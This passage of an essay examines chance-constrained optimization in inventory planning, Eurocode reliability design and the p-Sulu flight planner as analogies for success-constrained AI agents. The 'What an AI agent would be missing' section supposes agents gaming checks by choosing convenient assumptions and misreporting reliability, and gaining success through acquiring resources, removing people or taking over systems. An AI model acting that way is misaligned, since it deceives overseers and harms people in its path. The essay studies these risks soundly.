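This gives P(D ≤ s) = 19/20 = 0.95. The best stock is the 95% quantile of demand, the level that demand stays at or below 95% of the time. In the heating-oil example, with a mean of 100 and a standard deviation of 15, that is 124.7 units, the same stock the chance constraint required. *Chance-Constrained Equivalents of Some Stochastic Programming Problems* establishes equivalences of this kind for many scheduling and inventory problems. By the same formula, a required probability of 99% corresponds to a shortage cost of 99 times the cost of a leftover unit, and 99.9% to 999 times.

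With two levels of demand, a stock of 10 is again a best choice, tied with every larger amount up to 100 because 5% is exactly the break-even point. The expected loss from leftovers and shortages is 85.5. A perfect forecast reduces this loss to zero, so it is worth 85.5, compared with −4.5 under the conditional constraint.

Oddly, the two planners place the same orders after any forecast but disagree about whether to get one. Each stocks 10 when the probability of high demand is below 5% and 100 when it is above. The planner with the conditional constraint has to act as though shortages were expensive but counts only the cost of the stock, much as the bridge manager has to follow society's threshold but counts only a private loss.

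Pozzi and colleagues prove that information never hurts a planner who minimizes expected loss without such a constraint, which the stocking problem illustrates. Let q be the probability of high demand. Stocking 10 has an expected loss of 1,710q, and stocking 100 has an expected loss of 90(1 − q). The planner chooses whichever is lower, so a graph of the loss against q rises in a straight line to a peak at q = 0.05, then falls in another straight line. A forecast replaces q with several possible values whose average is still q. Because the graph never bends upwards, the average loss at those values can't exceed the loss at q. Under the conditional constraint, the corresponding graph is flat at 10 and jumps to 100 just above q = 0.05, so a forecast that might raise q above 0.05 can raise the average.

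The drawback is that someone has to put a figure on the harm from a failure, which a chance constraint doesn't require. That figure can change the decision. Suppose that a shortage of any size does a fixed amount of harm, and that the forecast is 100. If the harm is 50, the planner should give up rather than spend 100 to prevent it. If the harm is 1,000, the planner should buy the stock. Under a total constraint at 0.95, the planner gives up in both cases, while under a conditional one the planner buys in both.

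Bordley and Pollock raise a related objection to chance constraints in engineering. If one design just meets the required probability and another never fails but costs a penny more, a chance-constrained planner always picks the cheaper design. They warn that a manufacturer could lose a lawsuit for saving that penny. But they report that engineers rarely maximize expected utility, because writing down the utility function departs from normal practice and takes skills that product designers don't usually have.

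Their alternative requires the user to supply an average tolerable cost instead of a required probability. The engineer treats the highest tolerable cost as uncertain and maximizes the probability that the design both works and costs no more than that. For plans A to D, if the tolerable cost follows an exponential distribution with an average of 100, B scores best, at 0.90. If the average is 1,000, C scores best, at 0.97. Plan D scores practically zero in both cases because its cost of a million is almost certain to be intolerable. The method removes Blau's dilemma, but in this example the choice between a plan that costs 5 and one that costs 20 depends on the average the user supplies.

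## A steel bar of least weight with a required reliability

Structural engineers routinely use the kind of requirement that Bordley and Pollock criticized. In reliability-based design optimization, an engineer looks for the lightest or cheapest structure whose probability of failure stays below a set limit. Failure can mean collapse or something milder, such as a floor that sags too much. The field has standards, inspectors and a long record of real failures, so it tests the method better than a stocking problem.

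A steel bar that hangs from a ceiling and carries a load is simple enough to design by hand. A thicker bar is stronger but heavier, so the engineer wants the thinnest one that is reliable enough.

### How reliable a bar is

A limit state is the boundary between acceptable and unacceptable behaviour. The Joint Committee on Structural Safety (JCSS), an international group of specialists, explains in JCSS's *Annex C* that engineers describe this boundary with a function g, which is positive while the structure holds and zero or negative when it fails. Take a bar with cross-sectional area A, load S and yield strength R, the stress at which the steel starts to stretch permanently. Then

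g = A × R − S

Suppose the steel's strength R and the load S are independent and normally distributed. R has a mean of 250 MPa (newtons per square millimetre) and a standard deviation of 20 MPa, and S has a mean of 100 kN and a standard deviation of 20 kN. A bar with a cross-section of 400 mm² can just carry the average load at average strength, so it fails half the time.

The reliability index, β, is the number of standard deviations between the mean of g and zero. For this bar, in newtons and millimetres,

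β = (250A − 100,000) / √((20A)² + 20,000²)

Because g is normally distributed here, the probability of failure is Φ(−β). The last column of the table gives this probability if the engineer has misjudged the load's standard deviation and it is actually 30.

| Area (mm²) | β | Calculated probability of failure | Probability if the load's standard deviation is 30 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 692 | 3.0 | 1 in 740 | 1 in 74 |
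| 787 | 3.8 | 1 in 14,000 | 1 in 470 |
| 908 | 4.7 | 1 in 770,000 | 1 in 6,800 |

Raising β from 3.0 to 3.8 takes 14% more steel and makes the calculated probability of failure about 19 times smaller. But as with heating oil, a misjudged standard deviation matters more when the requirement is stricter. Here it multiplies the failure probability of the first bar by 10, of the second by 30 and of the third by more than 110, although the thicker bar is still safer.

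Some engineers maximize reliability instead, a problem that *Maximizing Reliability with Bayesian Optimization* (2026) addresses. For this bar, as for the broom, that problem has no solution, because β rises towards 12.5 as the area grows but never reaches it.

### Finding the likeliest way to fail

A bridge has many uncertain quantities, few of them normally distributed, and each evaluation of g may require a computer simulation. Engineers therefore usually use an approximation, the first-order reliability method, which JCSS sets out in three steps.

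The engineer first converts every uncertain quantity into a standard normal variable, with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. For the bar, these are u₁ = (R − 250)/20 and u₂ = (S − 100)/20, with S in kN. The mean values of R and S are now at the origin, and combinations farther from it are less likely.

The next step is to find the point on the failure boundary closest to the origin. This point, called the design point or most probable point, represents the most likely way for the structure to fail. For the 787 mm² bar, it lies 2.35 standard deviations below average strength and 2.99 above average load, at about 203 MPa and 160 kN.

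The distance from the origin to the design point is β, here √(2.35² + 2.99²) = 3.8. The last step replaces the failure boundary with a flat surface that touches it at the design point, which gives a failure probability of Φ(−β). The uncertainty in the load matters most because it contributes 2.99²/3.8², or about 62%, of β², so an engineer with money for one study should spend it on the load.

For the bar, the boundary is a straight line and the answer is exact. If the boundary is curved, the answer is approximate, and a second-order method can improve it by fitting a quadratic surface. Two equally close design points cause more trouble, because a search that finds only one of them can miss half the failure probability. JCSS considers these methods adequate for a wide range of problems, but notes that they rarely come with an estimate of their error, and suggests simulation as a check. Estimating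 a probability of 1 in 14,000 with a standard error of 10% takes about 1.4 million simulations of the bar.

### One loop or two

The most direct way to find the lightest acceptable design uses two loops. *High-dimensional reliability-based design optimization using stochastic emulators* (2026) describes an outer loop that proposes designs and an inner loop that estimates the failure probability of each. For the bar, the outer loop might try areas of 600, 700 and 800 mm², and the inner loop would return β values of 2.14, 3.07 and 3.90. Interpolating between the last two gives an area of about 787 mm² for the required β. This method is easy for a bar but very slow for a structure that needs hundreds of simulations for each reliability analysis.

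*Reliability based-design optimization using the directional bat algorithm* (2018) describes a decoupled method, which alternates between an ordinary design problem, with no probabilities in it, and a reliability assessment. A version for the bar starts at 400 mm² and finds the worst combination of strength and load within 3.8 standard deviations of average, which is 221.8 MPa and 170.6 kN. Carrying that load at that strength requires 769 mm². For a bar of that size, the worst combination is 203.7 MPa and 160.2 kN, which requires 787 mm², and another round barely changes the area.

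Single-loop methods replace the inner search with the mathematical conditions that its answer would satisfy. For the bar, this leaves one quadratic equation in A, a deterministic equivalent like the one for heating oil. Harder problems have no such simple solution. The 2018 paper cites a finding that one single-loop method was less stable and took more computation than the double loop. *Response surface single loop reliability-based design optimization with higher-order reliability assessment* (2021) reports that single-loop methods are generally less accurate because they don't locate the most probable point precisely. An engineer can therefore save computing time but end up with a structure whose true β is lower than the calculated one.

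### Where 3.8 comes from

In Europe the main targets appear in EN 1990, which sets the basis of design for all the other Eurocodes. BSI's *BS EN 1990:2002+A1:2005* (2005), the British edition, recommends minimum values of β for three classes of structure.

| Consequences of failure | Example | β for one year | β for 50 years | Failure probability over 50 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | Greenhouse | 4.2 | 3.3 | 1 in 2,100 |
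| Medium | Flats or offices | 4.7 | 3.8 | 1 in 14,000 |
| High | Grandstand | 5.2 | 4.3 | 1 in 120,000 |

The two columns of β express nearly the same requirement over different periods, so a β means little unless its period is given. A β of 4.7 for one year means a failure probability of 1.3 in a million each year. Over 50 independent years, this adds up to 65 in a million, close to the 72 in a million that a β of 3.8 for 50 years implies.

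JCSS's *Target Reliability* also accounts for the cost of safety. For a structure with moderate consequences, such as an office building, the one-year target reliability index is 4.4 if extra safety is cheap, 4.2 in the normal case and 3.3 if it is expensive. The permitted failure probability is a hundred times higher when extra safety is expensive than when it is cheap. The international standard ISO 2394, *General principles on reliability for structures*, is mainly a framework and prescribes no detailed design values. *Target reliability in (building) codes of practice* (Vrouwenvelder, 2023) gives a single table of targets for both ISO 2394 and the JCSS code.

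Vrouwenvelder also gives a simplified version of the economics. Let X be a design quantity such as thickness, C₁ the cost of each unit of it, C_f the cost of a failure and n the number of years. If the annual failure probability P falls exponentially with X, as e^(−X/a), the expected total cost is

C₀ + C₁X + nC_f P

and it is lowest when

P = aC₁ / (nC_f)

The best failure probability falls to a tenth if a failure would cost ten times as much, and doubles if the price of steel doubles.

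The JCSS targets are lower for existing structures and for very uncertain loads, where high reliability would cost too much. In the heating-oil case, a requirement that weakened when success was expensive looked like a poor guarantee. But a committee sets the JCSS targets in advance for whole classes of structure, so a designer who runs short of money can't relax them halfway through a project. JCSS also asks for more reliability in a part that could break without giving people enough warning to get out. Where the costs of a failure are extreme, it recommends a full cost-benefit analysis, which may conclude that nobody should build the structure.

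Economics is only one basis for reliability targets. Formal targets did not exist before about 1970, and Vrouwenvelder lists human safety, the environment and calibration to earlier codes among their origins. BSI names long experience of building as the leading principle for most of the safety factors in the Eurocodes. So the target of 3.8 is partly a judgement about acceptable risk and partly a description of how older, apparently satisfactory buildings score in the standard calculation.

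### Probabilities that engineers call nominal

Most designers never calculate β. Instead, they multiply the loads by one set of partial factors, divide the strengths by another, and check that the structure still holds. The usual Eurocode factors are 1.35 for permanent loads, such as the weight of the building, and 1.5 for variable ones, such as wind and snow.

Köhler, Hingorani and Sørensen (2023), in *Reliability Level of the Second Generation of the Eurocodes*, calculated the reliability these factors give in 810 representative cases. Under one of the three permitted ways to combine loads, the weighted average β over 50 years was 3.74, close to the target of 3.8. Individual cases ranged from 2.4 to 4.5, or from a failure probability of 1 in 120 to 1 in 290,000. The other two ways gave lower averages of 3.51 and 3.48. Yet after about 20 years of use in different countries, Köhler and colleagues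 knew of no evidence that any of these rules had raised failure rates.

They also calculated factors that would bring the cases closer together. The factor for permanent loads would drop to 1.19, the factor for snow would rise to 2.35, and the standard deviation of β would fall from 0.46 to 0.24. The committee revising EN 1990 had similar optimized figures but gave more weight to the track record of the existing factors. In *EN 1990 Eurocode* (2025), Formichi, who chairs the committee, quotes three reasons for caution from *Reliability background of the Eurocodes* (2024), a report from the European Commission's Joint Research Centre: one could question the theory behind the new factors, the existing ones had no bad record that called for urgent change, and the economic consequences could be far-reaching.

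Their caution makes sense given what they think the probabilities mean. BSI calls β and the failure probability "only notional values", used to calibrate codes and compare structures, that need not match actual failure rates. JCSS's *Annex D* considers three interpretations. The first treats a failure probability as a prediction of how many of a large group of similar structures will fail, which JCSS rules out because the data are far too scarce. Under the second, the numbers have no meaning outside the procedure, so a code that assumed larger standard deviations and allowed a correspondingly higher failure probability would be just as good. JCSS finds that hard to maintain and prefers the third, in which the probabilities are degrees of belief. These should be right on average over many decisions if the judgements behind them are neither too optimistic nor too pessimistic overall.

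None of these calculated probabilities includes gross errors, such as a misread drawing or a missing weld. JCSS names these errors as a main reason calculated probabilities differ from real failure rates. Terwel (2014) reports in *Structural safety* that investigations trace 80–85% of structural failures to inadequacies in design and construction that involve human and organizational factors.

Suppose that 80 of every 100 failures come from such errors and 20 from the causes in the calculation. If engineers raised β from 3.0 to 3.8 everywhere, they would prevent about 19 of the 20, and 81 failures would remain. This is too pessimistic because it assumes that extra steel does nothing about errors, when a thicker bar survives some mistakes. Errors may also account for such a high share partly because codes have made other failures rare. Still, Thorburn and MacArthur were probably right to warn,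 as the European codes arrived, that too much emphasis on partial factors disguises the real risk. They thought adjusting the factors affected economy and serviceability, while gross error was the greatest danger to the public.

### Margins that nobody wrote down

Ordinary design leaves a good deal of unplanned strength in a structure, some of it from simplified rules. To spare designers the search for the design point, EN 1990 lets them assume a load 0.7β standard deviations above its average and a strength 0.8β standard deviations below its average. For the bar with β = 3.8, these values are 153.2 kN and 189.2 MPa, so it needs 810 mm² of steel. The exact calculation gives 787 mm². Both bars comply, but switching to the exact method saves 3% of the steel and about doubles the calculated failure probability.

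Other margins come from conservative formulas. In the figures that Köhler and colleagues use, steel beams are on average 15% stronger in bending than the design formula predicts, and aluminium beams 27% stronger. A designer with a better formula can remove that margin too, perhaps with good reason, but the margin also protected the structure against errors that no formula covers.

A third kind of margin comes from making parts the same size for convenience. Suppose that ten bars hold up a platform, which falls if any one of them breaks. One bar carries an average of 100 kN and the other nine carry 80 kN each, all with a standard deviation of 20 kN and independent of one another. To avoid cutting different sizes, a builder makes all ten bars 787 mm², so nine are stronger than they need to be, and the platform's failure probability is about 1 in 11,000. An optimizer trims the nine to 689 mm²,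 which gives each a β of exactly 3.8. That saves 11% of the steel but raises the platform's failure probability nearly eightfold, to about 1 in 1,400, although every bar still meets its requirement. A joint chance constraint would prevent this, but dividing it among the parts is a separate problem. JCSS asks for higher reliability where a structure has several equally important ways to fail, which minimizing weight tends to produce.

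The ten bars fail independently, but J. M. T. Thompson's 1972 paper *Optimization as a generator of structural instability* concerns a worse case, in which the ways of failing interact. A thin-walled column under compression can bow sideways as a whole, or its walls can wrinkle. With a fixed amount of metal, a wider and thinner tube resists bowing better and wrinkling worse. Extra strength against only one of these failures looks like waste, so optimization leads to the shape for which both happen at the same load. But in that shape, a slight bow or wrinkle makes the column more prone to the other, so a tiny manufacturing flaw can bring it down well below the calculated load. The best design for a perfect column can therefore be among the most sensitive to imperfections in a real one. Thompson and Hunt later gave such instabilities a general mathematical treatment in *A bifurcation theory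 for the instabilities of optimization and design*.

Engineers who know about the interaction account for it by putting the imperfections into the model. They can't do this for interactions that nobody has noticed yet. Before optimization, a structure can be safe from those by luck, because its different strengths happen to be unequal.

### Searching among imperfect estimates

The probabilities in the JCSS code are supposed to be right on average. But a search for the lightest acceptable design favors designs that look reliable for their weight, and a design can look that way because it is good or because its reliability is overestimated. The chosen design therefore tends to be less reliable than estimated, an effect decision analysts call the optimizer's curse.

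Suppose the required β is 3.8 and a computer proposes light designs whose true β is only 3.0. Its estimates of β are right on average, with a standard error of 0.3. A design passes by mistake if its estimate is at least 0.8 too high, which has a probability of about 0.4%. The chance that at least one passes is 4% with 10 designs, 32% with 100, and 98% with 1,000. If one does pass and all the designs that truly meet the requirement are heavier, the search selects a design that fails about 19 times as often as the requirement allows.

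This depends on the errors differing from design to design. If the engineer misjudges the load, the error affects every bar, so the search can't favor some bars because of it. But errors can vary between designs when the engineer uses a surrogate model, a fast approximation fitted to a limited number of full simulations, because simulating every candidate is impractical. *Integration of local and global surrogates for failure probability estimation* (2026) explains that too few samples, or badly placed ones, can give biased or unreliable failure probabilities. A search can then drift towards designs whose failure probability the surrogate underestimates.

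*Generative Reliability-Based Design Optimization Using In-Context Learning Capabilities of Large Language Models* (2025) uses language models for this kind of design and estimates reliability by running Monte Carlo simulation, meaning repeated random trials, on a surrogate. More trials give a more precise estimate of how often the surrogate fails, but they don't make the surrogate more accurate. A language model that can propose thousands of candidates also makes the selection problem worse, unless someone checks the selected design with the full model.

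*Reliability-based Topology Optimization using Large Deviation Theory* (2026) checks designs for a framework of bars in this way. In 10,000 random trials, the design from the paper's own method had a failure probability of 0.009, within the limit, while one of the two designs it was compared with had 0.04. The design that met the requirement had more and thicker bars than one made without any reliability constraint. Ten thousand trials are enough for probabilities of this size, but at 1 in 14,000 they would probably produce one failure or none.

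Another defence is to build the uncertainty into the requirement. *Cutting the Double Loop* (del Rosario, Fenrich and Iaccarino, 2018) adds margins for the limited data behind a design, including a stricter kind that guarantees the required reliability at a chosen confidence level. This is sound for one design, but if an engineer used a separate 95% guarantee for each of 1,000 designs, with independent errors, about 50 of the guarantees could be wrong, and the lightest design's might well be one of them.

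Distributionally robust design goes further and requires a structure to be reliable under every distribution in some set. If the set includes all distributions with the assumed means and standard deviations, no bar is thick enough, because the steel's strength could be zero with a probability of 0.6% and still have a mean of 250 MPa and a standard deviation of 20 MPa. A smaller set keeps both distributions normal and lets the load's standard deviation range from 20 to 30. The lightest bar with a β of at least 3.8 throughout that range has an area of 938 mm², 19% more than before. The extra steel seems justified as protection against a plausible mistake, but the protection covers only the distributions in the set.

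### What an AI agent would be missing

A success-constrained agent searches much as the engineer's computer does. Structural engineers have made this approach work fairly well for buildings, which counts in its favour, but much of the safety comes from outside the calculation.

Designers don't set the required reliability, and they choose only some of the assumptions. Formichi notes that national authorities decide the target reliability. Under JCSS's *Reliability*, engineers calculate failure probabilities with standardized types of distribution except in special situations. If several distributions fit the data equally well, JCSS recommends the one that gives the lowest reliability. An agent that builds its own model of the world has no such restriction, and if it searches over assumptions as well as designs, it will find assumptions that make a lighter bar appear reliable enough. For example,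 if it convinced itself that the load's standard deviation was 15 instead of 20, it could cut the bar from 787 to 715 mm² and still report a β of 3.8. The bar would fail about nine times as often as reported.

For structures whose failure would have the most serious consequences, BSI also recommends that a separate organization check the design and a third party inspect the construction. For the least serious, the designer's own check is enough. An independent check protects well against selected errors. If the second estimate in the earlier example is as accurate as the first and makes independent mistakes, it wrongly passes only 0.4% of the bad designs that reach it. It works less well if the search continues after each rejection, because about 15 out of a million bad designs would pass both checks. An agent might submit that many designs for approval, though a human engineer wouldn't,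 so whoever checks the agent's plans needs to know how many it tried.

The Eurocodes also limit how bad a failure can be, which a chance constraint does not. The new edition of EN 1990 explicitly requires robustness, which Formichi describes as the ability to withstand unforeseen events without damage out of proportion to the cause. For example, the loss of one column shouldn't bring down the whole building. For most structures, designers using the standard can assume that ordinary design provides enough robustness. That assumption wouldn't be safe for a plan from an agent that had removed every unneeded margin.

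The biggest difference is that the engineer can make the bar more reliable by increasing its area, and perhaps by changing its steel. More area helps against heavy loads, weak steel, rust and sloppy work alike, so a crude safety factor works even when the probabilities are wrong. An agent asked for a higher probability of success has no single dimension to increase. It may double-check its work, or it may acquire more resources, remove people who could interfere, or take over the systems its plan depends on. Unlike extra steel, an agent's extra margin of success usually consists of further actions, each with effects of its own.

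## Planning a flight path by dividing up the allowed risk

An aircraft may pass several hazards on one flight, so its route planner has to decide how much of the allowed risk to take at each. Ono and colleagues wrote a program called the p-Sulu Planner to do this. Boeing, which had a concept for small automated aircraft that would carry individuals and families, paid for part of the work. In the main example, a passenger wants to fly from Provincetown to Bedford in Massachusetts by way of a scenic area, while avoiding a storm and a no-fly zone. The planner looks for the flight that uses the least fuel or time while keeping the probability of entering either one below 0.0001%.

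The user supplies a probability distribution for the aircraft's starting position, a model of how it responds to its controls and to turbulence, a cost to minimize, and a list of where the aircraft has to be and when. In the example, it has to reach the scenic area within 30 time units, stay there for between 5 and 10, and land in Bedford within 60. The planner returns a schedule and a sequence of control settings, such as accelerations. During the flight, a feedback rule corrects deviations from the planned path so errors don't build up, and the planner allows for these corrections when it calculates the risk.

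Every requirement belongs to exactly one joint chance constraint, and each constraint has its own risk bound. The passenger accepts a 1% probability of missing the scenic area or one of the airports, but the planner can't use any of that 1% to fly closer to the storm.

### One risk bound, many margins

Even a simple flight involves many conditions, because the aircraft has to be on the right side of every boundary at every time step. The joint chance constraint covers all of them together, and there is no simple formula for that probability. Ono and colleagues avoid calculating it by using Boole's inequality, which states that the probability of at least one of several events is no more than the sum of their separate probabilities:

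P(A₁ or A₂ or … or Aₙ) ≤ P(A₁) + P(A₂) + … + P(Aₙ)

Let Aᵢ be the event that the aircraft violates condition i, and let δᵢ be that condition's share of the allowed risk Δ. If P(Aᵢ) ≤ δᵢ for every condition, and the shares add up to no more than Δ, then the probability of violating at least one condition is at most Δ. Ono and colleagues call the choice of shares risk allocation.

The planner converts each share δᵢ into a safety margin, using the same calculation that gave the safety stock of heating oil. If the aircraft's distance from a boundary is normally distributed with standard deviation σ, the planned path must stay at least zᵢσ from the boundary, where Φ(zᵢ) = 1 − δᵢ. Once every margin is set, the problem is deterministic, and the planner only has to find the minimum-cost path that stays outside the margins.

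Boole's inequality overstates the risk when violations can happen together, because adding their probabilities counts the overlap more than once. If no two violations can happen together, the sum is exact. If n violations always happen together and have equal shares of Δ, the true probability of failure is Δ/n. If the violations are independent and their probabilities add up to 1%, the true probability of failure is still more than 0.99%. Ono and colleagues expect the sum to be nearly exact in most practical problems, partly because an aircraft that hits one obstacle doesn't go on to hit another.

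### Why the planner cuts close at corners

*Efficient Motion Planning Algorithm for Stochastic Dynamic Systems with Constraints on Probability of Failure* (Ono and Williams, 2008) uses a racing car to explain how to divide up the allowed risk. The driver has to finish as fast as possible with at most a 0.1% probability of hitting a wall. A good driver goes close to the wall at the corner, where this shortens the path, and stays well clear of it on the straight, where going close would save no time. This works better than keeping the same distance from the wall all the way round.

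Suppose a track has a sharp corner, where each unit of margin adds 10 to the cost, and a gentle bend, where each unit adds 1. The standard deviation is 1 in both places, and the total allowed risk Δ is 1%. An even split gives each place 0.5% of risk and a margin of 2.576, for a total cost of 28.33. If the corner gets 0.9% and the bend 0.1%, the margins are 2.366 and 3.090, and the cost falls to 26.75. The best split, about 0.93% for the corner and 0.07% for the bend, costs 26.73.

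More than nine in ten crashes would then happen at the corner. This makes no difference to a driver who cares only about whether the car crashes, but spectators behind the corner wall face almost twice the risk they did under the even split. The planner allocates risk where it saves the most, regardless of who is exposed. A user can prevent this by giving that wall its own chance constraint, but must anticipate the problem.

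### Finding the best shares

Ono and Williams, in *Iterative Risk Allocation*, start from equal shares and improve them step by step:

1. Give every boundary at every time step an equal share of Δ.
2. Turn the shares into margins, and find the cheapest path that stays outside them.
3. Check which margins the path touches. If it touches all of them or none, stop.
4. Where the path doesn't touch a margin, its actual risk is lower than its share. Reduce the share part of the way towards the actual risk.
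5. Add up the risk that this frees, and divide it equally among the margins that the path does touch, which makes them thinner.
6. Return to step 2, and repeat until the cost barely changes.

The cost cannot rise from one round to the next. Step 4 widens only the margins that the current path doesn't touch, and never by enough to reach it, so that path remains acceptable. Step 5 then narrows the other margins, which can only add to the acceptable paths and may include lower-cost ones.

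Ono and Williams prove that choosing the shares is a convex problem if the cost is convex, the system is linear with normally distributed disturbances, and Δ is at most 50%. Their algorithm can still stop too early. On the race track, the car touches both margins from the start, so the algorithm stops at the even split and misses the split with the lower cost. The p-Sulu Planner avoids this by optimizing the shares and the path together. Obstacles make the problem harder because the path can pass each one on either side. The planner searches through the combinations of sides and discards any that can't improve on the best path found so far.

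The iterative algorithm helps most when some of the allowed risk would otherwise go unused. Suppose the track also has a stretch so wide that the car has almost no chance of hitting the wall. With equal shares, a third of the allowed risk goes to that stretch, where almost none of it is used.

| Method | Share at the corner | Share at the bend | Share on the wide stretch | Cost | Probability of a crash |
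|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal shares | 0.33% | 0.33% | 0.33% | 29.84 | 0.67% |
| Iterative algorithm | 0.50% | 0.50% | about 0 | 28.33 | 1.00% |
| Shares and path optimized together | 0.93% | 0.07% | about 0 | 26.73 | 1.00% |

### Tests on aircraft, an underwater vehicle and spacecraft

Ono and colleagues simulated three flights from Provincetown to Bedford, with three no-fly zones and no storm. They compared the p-Sulu Planner with its predecessor, Sulu, which ignores uncertainty. Sulu's paths left no margin and entered a no-fly zone with a probability of 23–37%. The p-Sulu Planner reduced this to about 0.003%, within a bound of 0.01%, and its paths had a 12–14% higher cost. It took 1–6.5 minutes to plan a flight, compared with 2–5 seconds for Sulu. The user had also allowed a 10% probability of missing the correct runway at either end, and the planner used about 9%. That risk would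 be unacceptable on a real flight, but the planner minimizes cost and only reduces risk enough to stay within the limit it is given.

In another test, Ono and colleagues placed an obstacle at random 100 times and planned a vehicle's path around it each time, with a risk bound of 1%. With optimized shares, the average probability of failure was 0.95% and the average cost was 0.672. Equal shares gave a failure probability of only 0.02%, at a cost of 0.726. Planning took 25 seconds with optimized shares and 0.4 seconds with equal shares. Adding feedback to the optimized plan lowered the cost slightly further, to 0.666, but doubled the planning time.

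A third method, Particle Control, plans against a random sample of disturbances, here 100, and limits how many of them may cause a failure. Its paths had the lowest cost, 0.635, but failed 12.4% of the time. A path that only just avoids failure in 100 sampled cases will fail in many others. Ono and colleagues also tried a planner that penalizes failure instead of bounding its probability. With a penalty of 10, the probability of failure ranged from 9.6% to 100%, depending on where the obstacle was.

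A small change in the bound can also lead to a very different plan. In a simulated room, the vehicle could take a narrow gap beside an obstacle or go the long way round. With a bound of 10%, it took the gap at a cost of 1.21. With a bound of 1%, it went round at a cost of 3.64, and tightening the bound to 0.1% added only 0.20 to the cost.

One of the planned paths in the paper appears to cut across an obstacle. The planner checks the vehicle's position only at each time step, so a path can be clear at every step and still cross a corner in between. This is a clear case of a cost minimizer finding a shortcut that its constraints don't rule out. The reported failure probabilities count only violations at the time steps, so they leave out such crossings. Ono and colleagues point to a known way of tightening the constraints that would fix this.

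The rendezvous test used a model of a Japanese cargo spacecraft approaching the International Space Station. The spacecraft has to stay inside a cone below the station so that its guidance laser reflects back properly, and stop at several points on the way. Ono and colleagues allowed a 0.5% probability of leaving the cone and another 0.5% of missing a stopping point. They measured fuel use by the total change in velocity the thrusters must provide.

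| Planner | Probability of leaving the cone | Probability of missing a stopping point | Change in velocity (m/s) | Planning time (seconds) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sulu | 92% | about 100% | 7.30 | 3.9 |
| p-Sulu | 0.24% | 0.29% | 7.32 | 11.4 |
| Conventional path through the middle of the cone | under 0.0001% | under 0.0001% | 8.73 | 0.09 |

On the approach, the p-Sulu Planner's path was far safer than Sulu's and used 0.2% more fuel. It used 16% less fuel than the conventional path but was thousands of times more likely to fail.

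Ono and Williams had found a similar pattern in 2008 with an underwater vehicle that maps the sea floor. The vehicle gets better images closer to the bottom, so the planner minimized its average height while keeping the probability of a collision below 5%. An older, very cautious approximation kept the vehicle an average of 99.3 metres above the sea floor, with a collision probability of less than 0.001%. Iterative risk allocation lowered the average to 55.2 metres and raised the collision probability to 3.7%. It took 4.1 seconds to compute, compared with 1.9 for the older approximation. Particle Control took eight minutes to plan a 100-second dive and exceeded the 5% limit.

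*Covariance Steering with Optimal Risk Allocation* (Pilipovsky and Tsiotras, 2020) added risk allocation to a method that controls both a spacecraft's average path and how widely its actual position can vary around that path. In the paper's test, a 300 kg spacecraft docked with another while staying in its line of sight, with the allowed probability of failure set at 3%. Dividing this risk equally gave a true failure probability of 1.23%. Optimizing the division raised it to 2.998% but lowered the cost only slightly.

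Engineers are still developing these methods. *Robust Spacecraft Low-Thrust Trajectory Design* (2026) and *Convex Block-Cholesky Approach to Risk-Constrained Low-thrust Trajectory Design under Operational Uncertainty* (2026) apply them to spacecraft whose engines push gently for long periods. In *Stochastic Model Predictive Control with Online Risk Allocation and Feedback Gain Selection*, Barbosa and Löfberg (2026) warn that alternating between optimizing the risk shares and optimizing the feedback rule may never converge to even a locally best plan. They instead prepare a set of feedback rules in advance, then choose the rule and the shares in a single optimization.

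Their method is one of a family of controllers that carry out the first step of a plan and then replan from the new position. The risk bound applies only to the period each plan covers, so the full allowance is available again every time the controller replans. An aircraft that replanned 15 times, with a 1% allowance each time, could have a total failure probability as high as 14%.

### Using up the whole allowance

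In these four tests, the older method left most of the allowed risk unused, and the optimizer used much more of it.

| Test | Risk bound | Failure probability with the older method | Failure probability after optimizing | Change in cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Underwater vehicle | 5% | under 0.001% | 3.7% | −44% |
| Random obstacle | 1% | 0.02% | 0.95% | −7% |
| Space station, leaving the cone | 0.5% | under 0.0001% | 0.24% | −16% |
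| Docking | 3% | 1.23% | 3.00% | slightly lower |

Some of the allowed risk still goes unused in the underwater and space station tests, probably because failures at successive time steps overlap. A spacecraft that has drifted out of the cone may still be outside it at the next time step, and Boole's inequality adds the probabilities of both failures without subtracting the overlap. A more accurate approximation would let the planner use that remaining risk too.

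Researchers in this field regard unused risk as a flaw because it suggests that a lower-cost plan was available. Pilipovsky and Tsiotras write that equal shares, which give a 1.23% probability of failure, do "not even come close to the desired design" of 3%. But 3% is the highest probability of failure that the user will tolerate, and anyone who depends on the spacecraft would prefer 1.23%.

The savings can be small relative to the risk involved. For the random obstacle, optimizing the shares cut the cost by 7% but made failure 43 times as likely. For the space station approach, it saved about 12 kg of fuel for a 16,500 kg spacecraft. That saving is worthwhile only if a failure is less bad than using a few thousand extra kilograms of fuel. This might be true of an aborted approach, but not of a collision with the station.

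The unused risk also protected the vehicle from errors and omissions in the model, like the misjudged standard deviation that made the steel bar much less reliable. If a plan's calculated failure probability is 0.02%, it would take a fairly large error for the real probability to be 1%, but at 0.95% a very small error would be enough.

The planner's defenders can reply that it did what the user asked, and that the stated bound still holds if the model is correct. The old slack was an unintended result of a crude approximation, which gave some flights a lot of protection and others little. A user who wants more protection can ask for a lower bound, and an optimizer will provide it at a lower cost than equal shares would. On the race track with the wide stretch, equal shares gave a cost of 29.84 and a crash probability of 0.67%. An optimizer with a bound of 0.67% lowers the cost to about 28.3.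 So roughly half of the saving from 29.84 to 26.73 comes from distributing the same total risk better, and the other half comes from taking more risk.

This answer works for users who know how much slack their old planner left, but many won't. People often judge a bound like 1% by how well it has worked so far. If their planner was wasteful, the results they were happy with came from an actual failure probability of 0.02%. When they install a better optimizer and leave the bound at 1%, they could see 43 times as many failures without having relaxed any requirement.

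As it became more capable, a success-constrained AI agent could become less safe in the same way. With a required success probability of 0.99, an early version might succeed 99.9% of the time because it isn't good enough at planning to find the lowest-cost acceptable plan. A more capable version would find that plan, and its success probability would fall towards 0.99. To keep the earlier level of safety, users would have to raise the requirement, and they would know by how much only if they had measured how often the earlier version failed.

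## A Mars landing site and the price hidden in a probability requirement

A required probability of success implies a price for failure, even if the user has never thought of one. Masahiro Ono, who led the work on the p-Sulu Planner, later helped to build a planner that computes this price. *Chance-Constrained Dynamic Programming with Application to Risk-Aware Robotic Space Exploration* (Ono, Pavone and colleagues, 2014) reports a test of the planner on a simulated Mars landing. The planner chooses where the spacecraft should aim to give its rover the shortest drive after landing while keeping the probability of a crash within a set limit.

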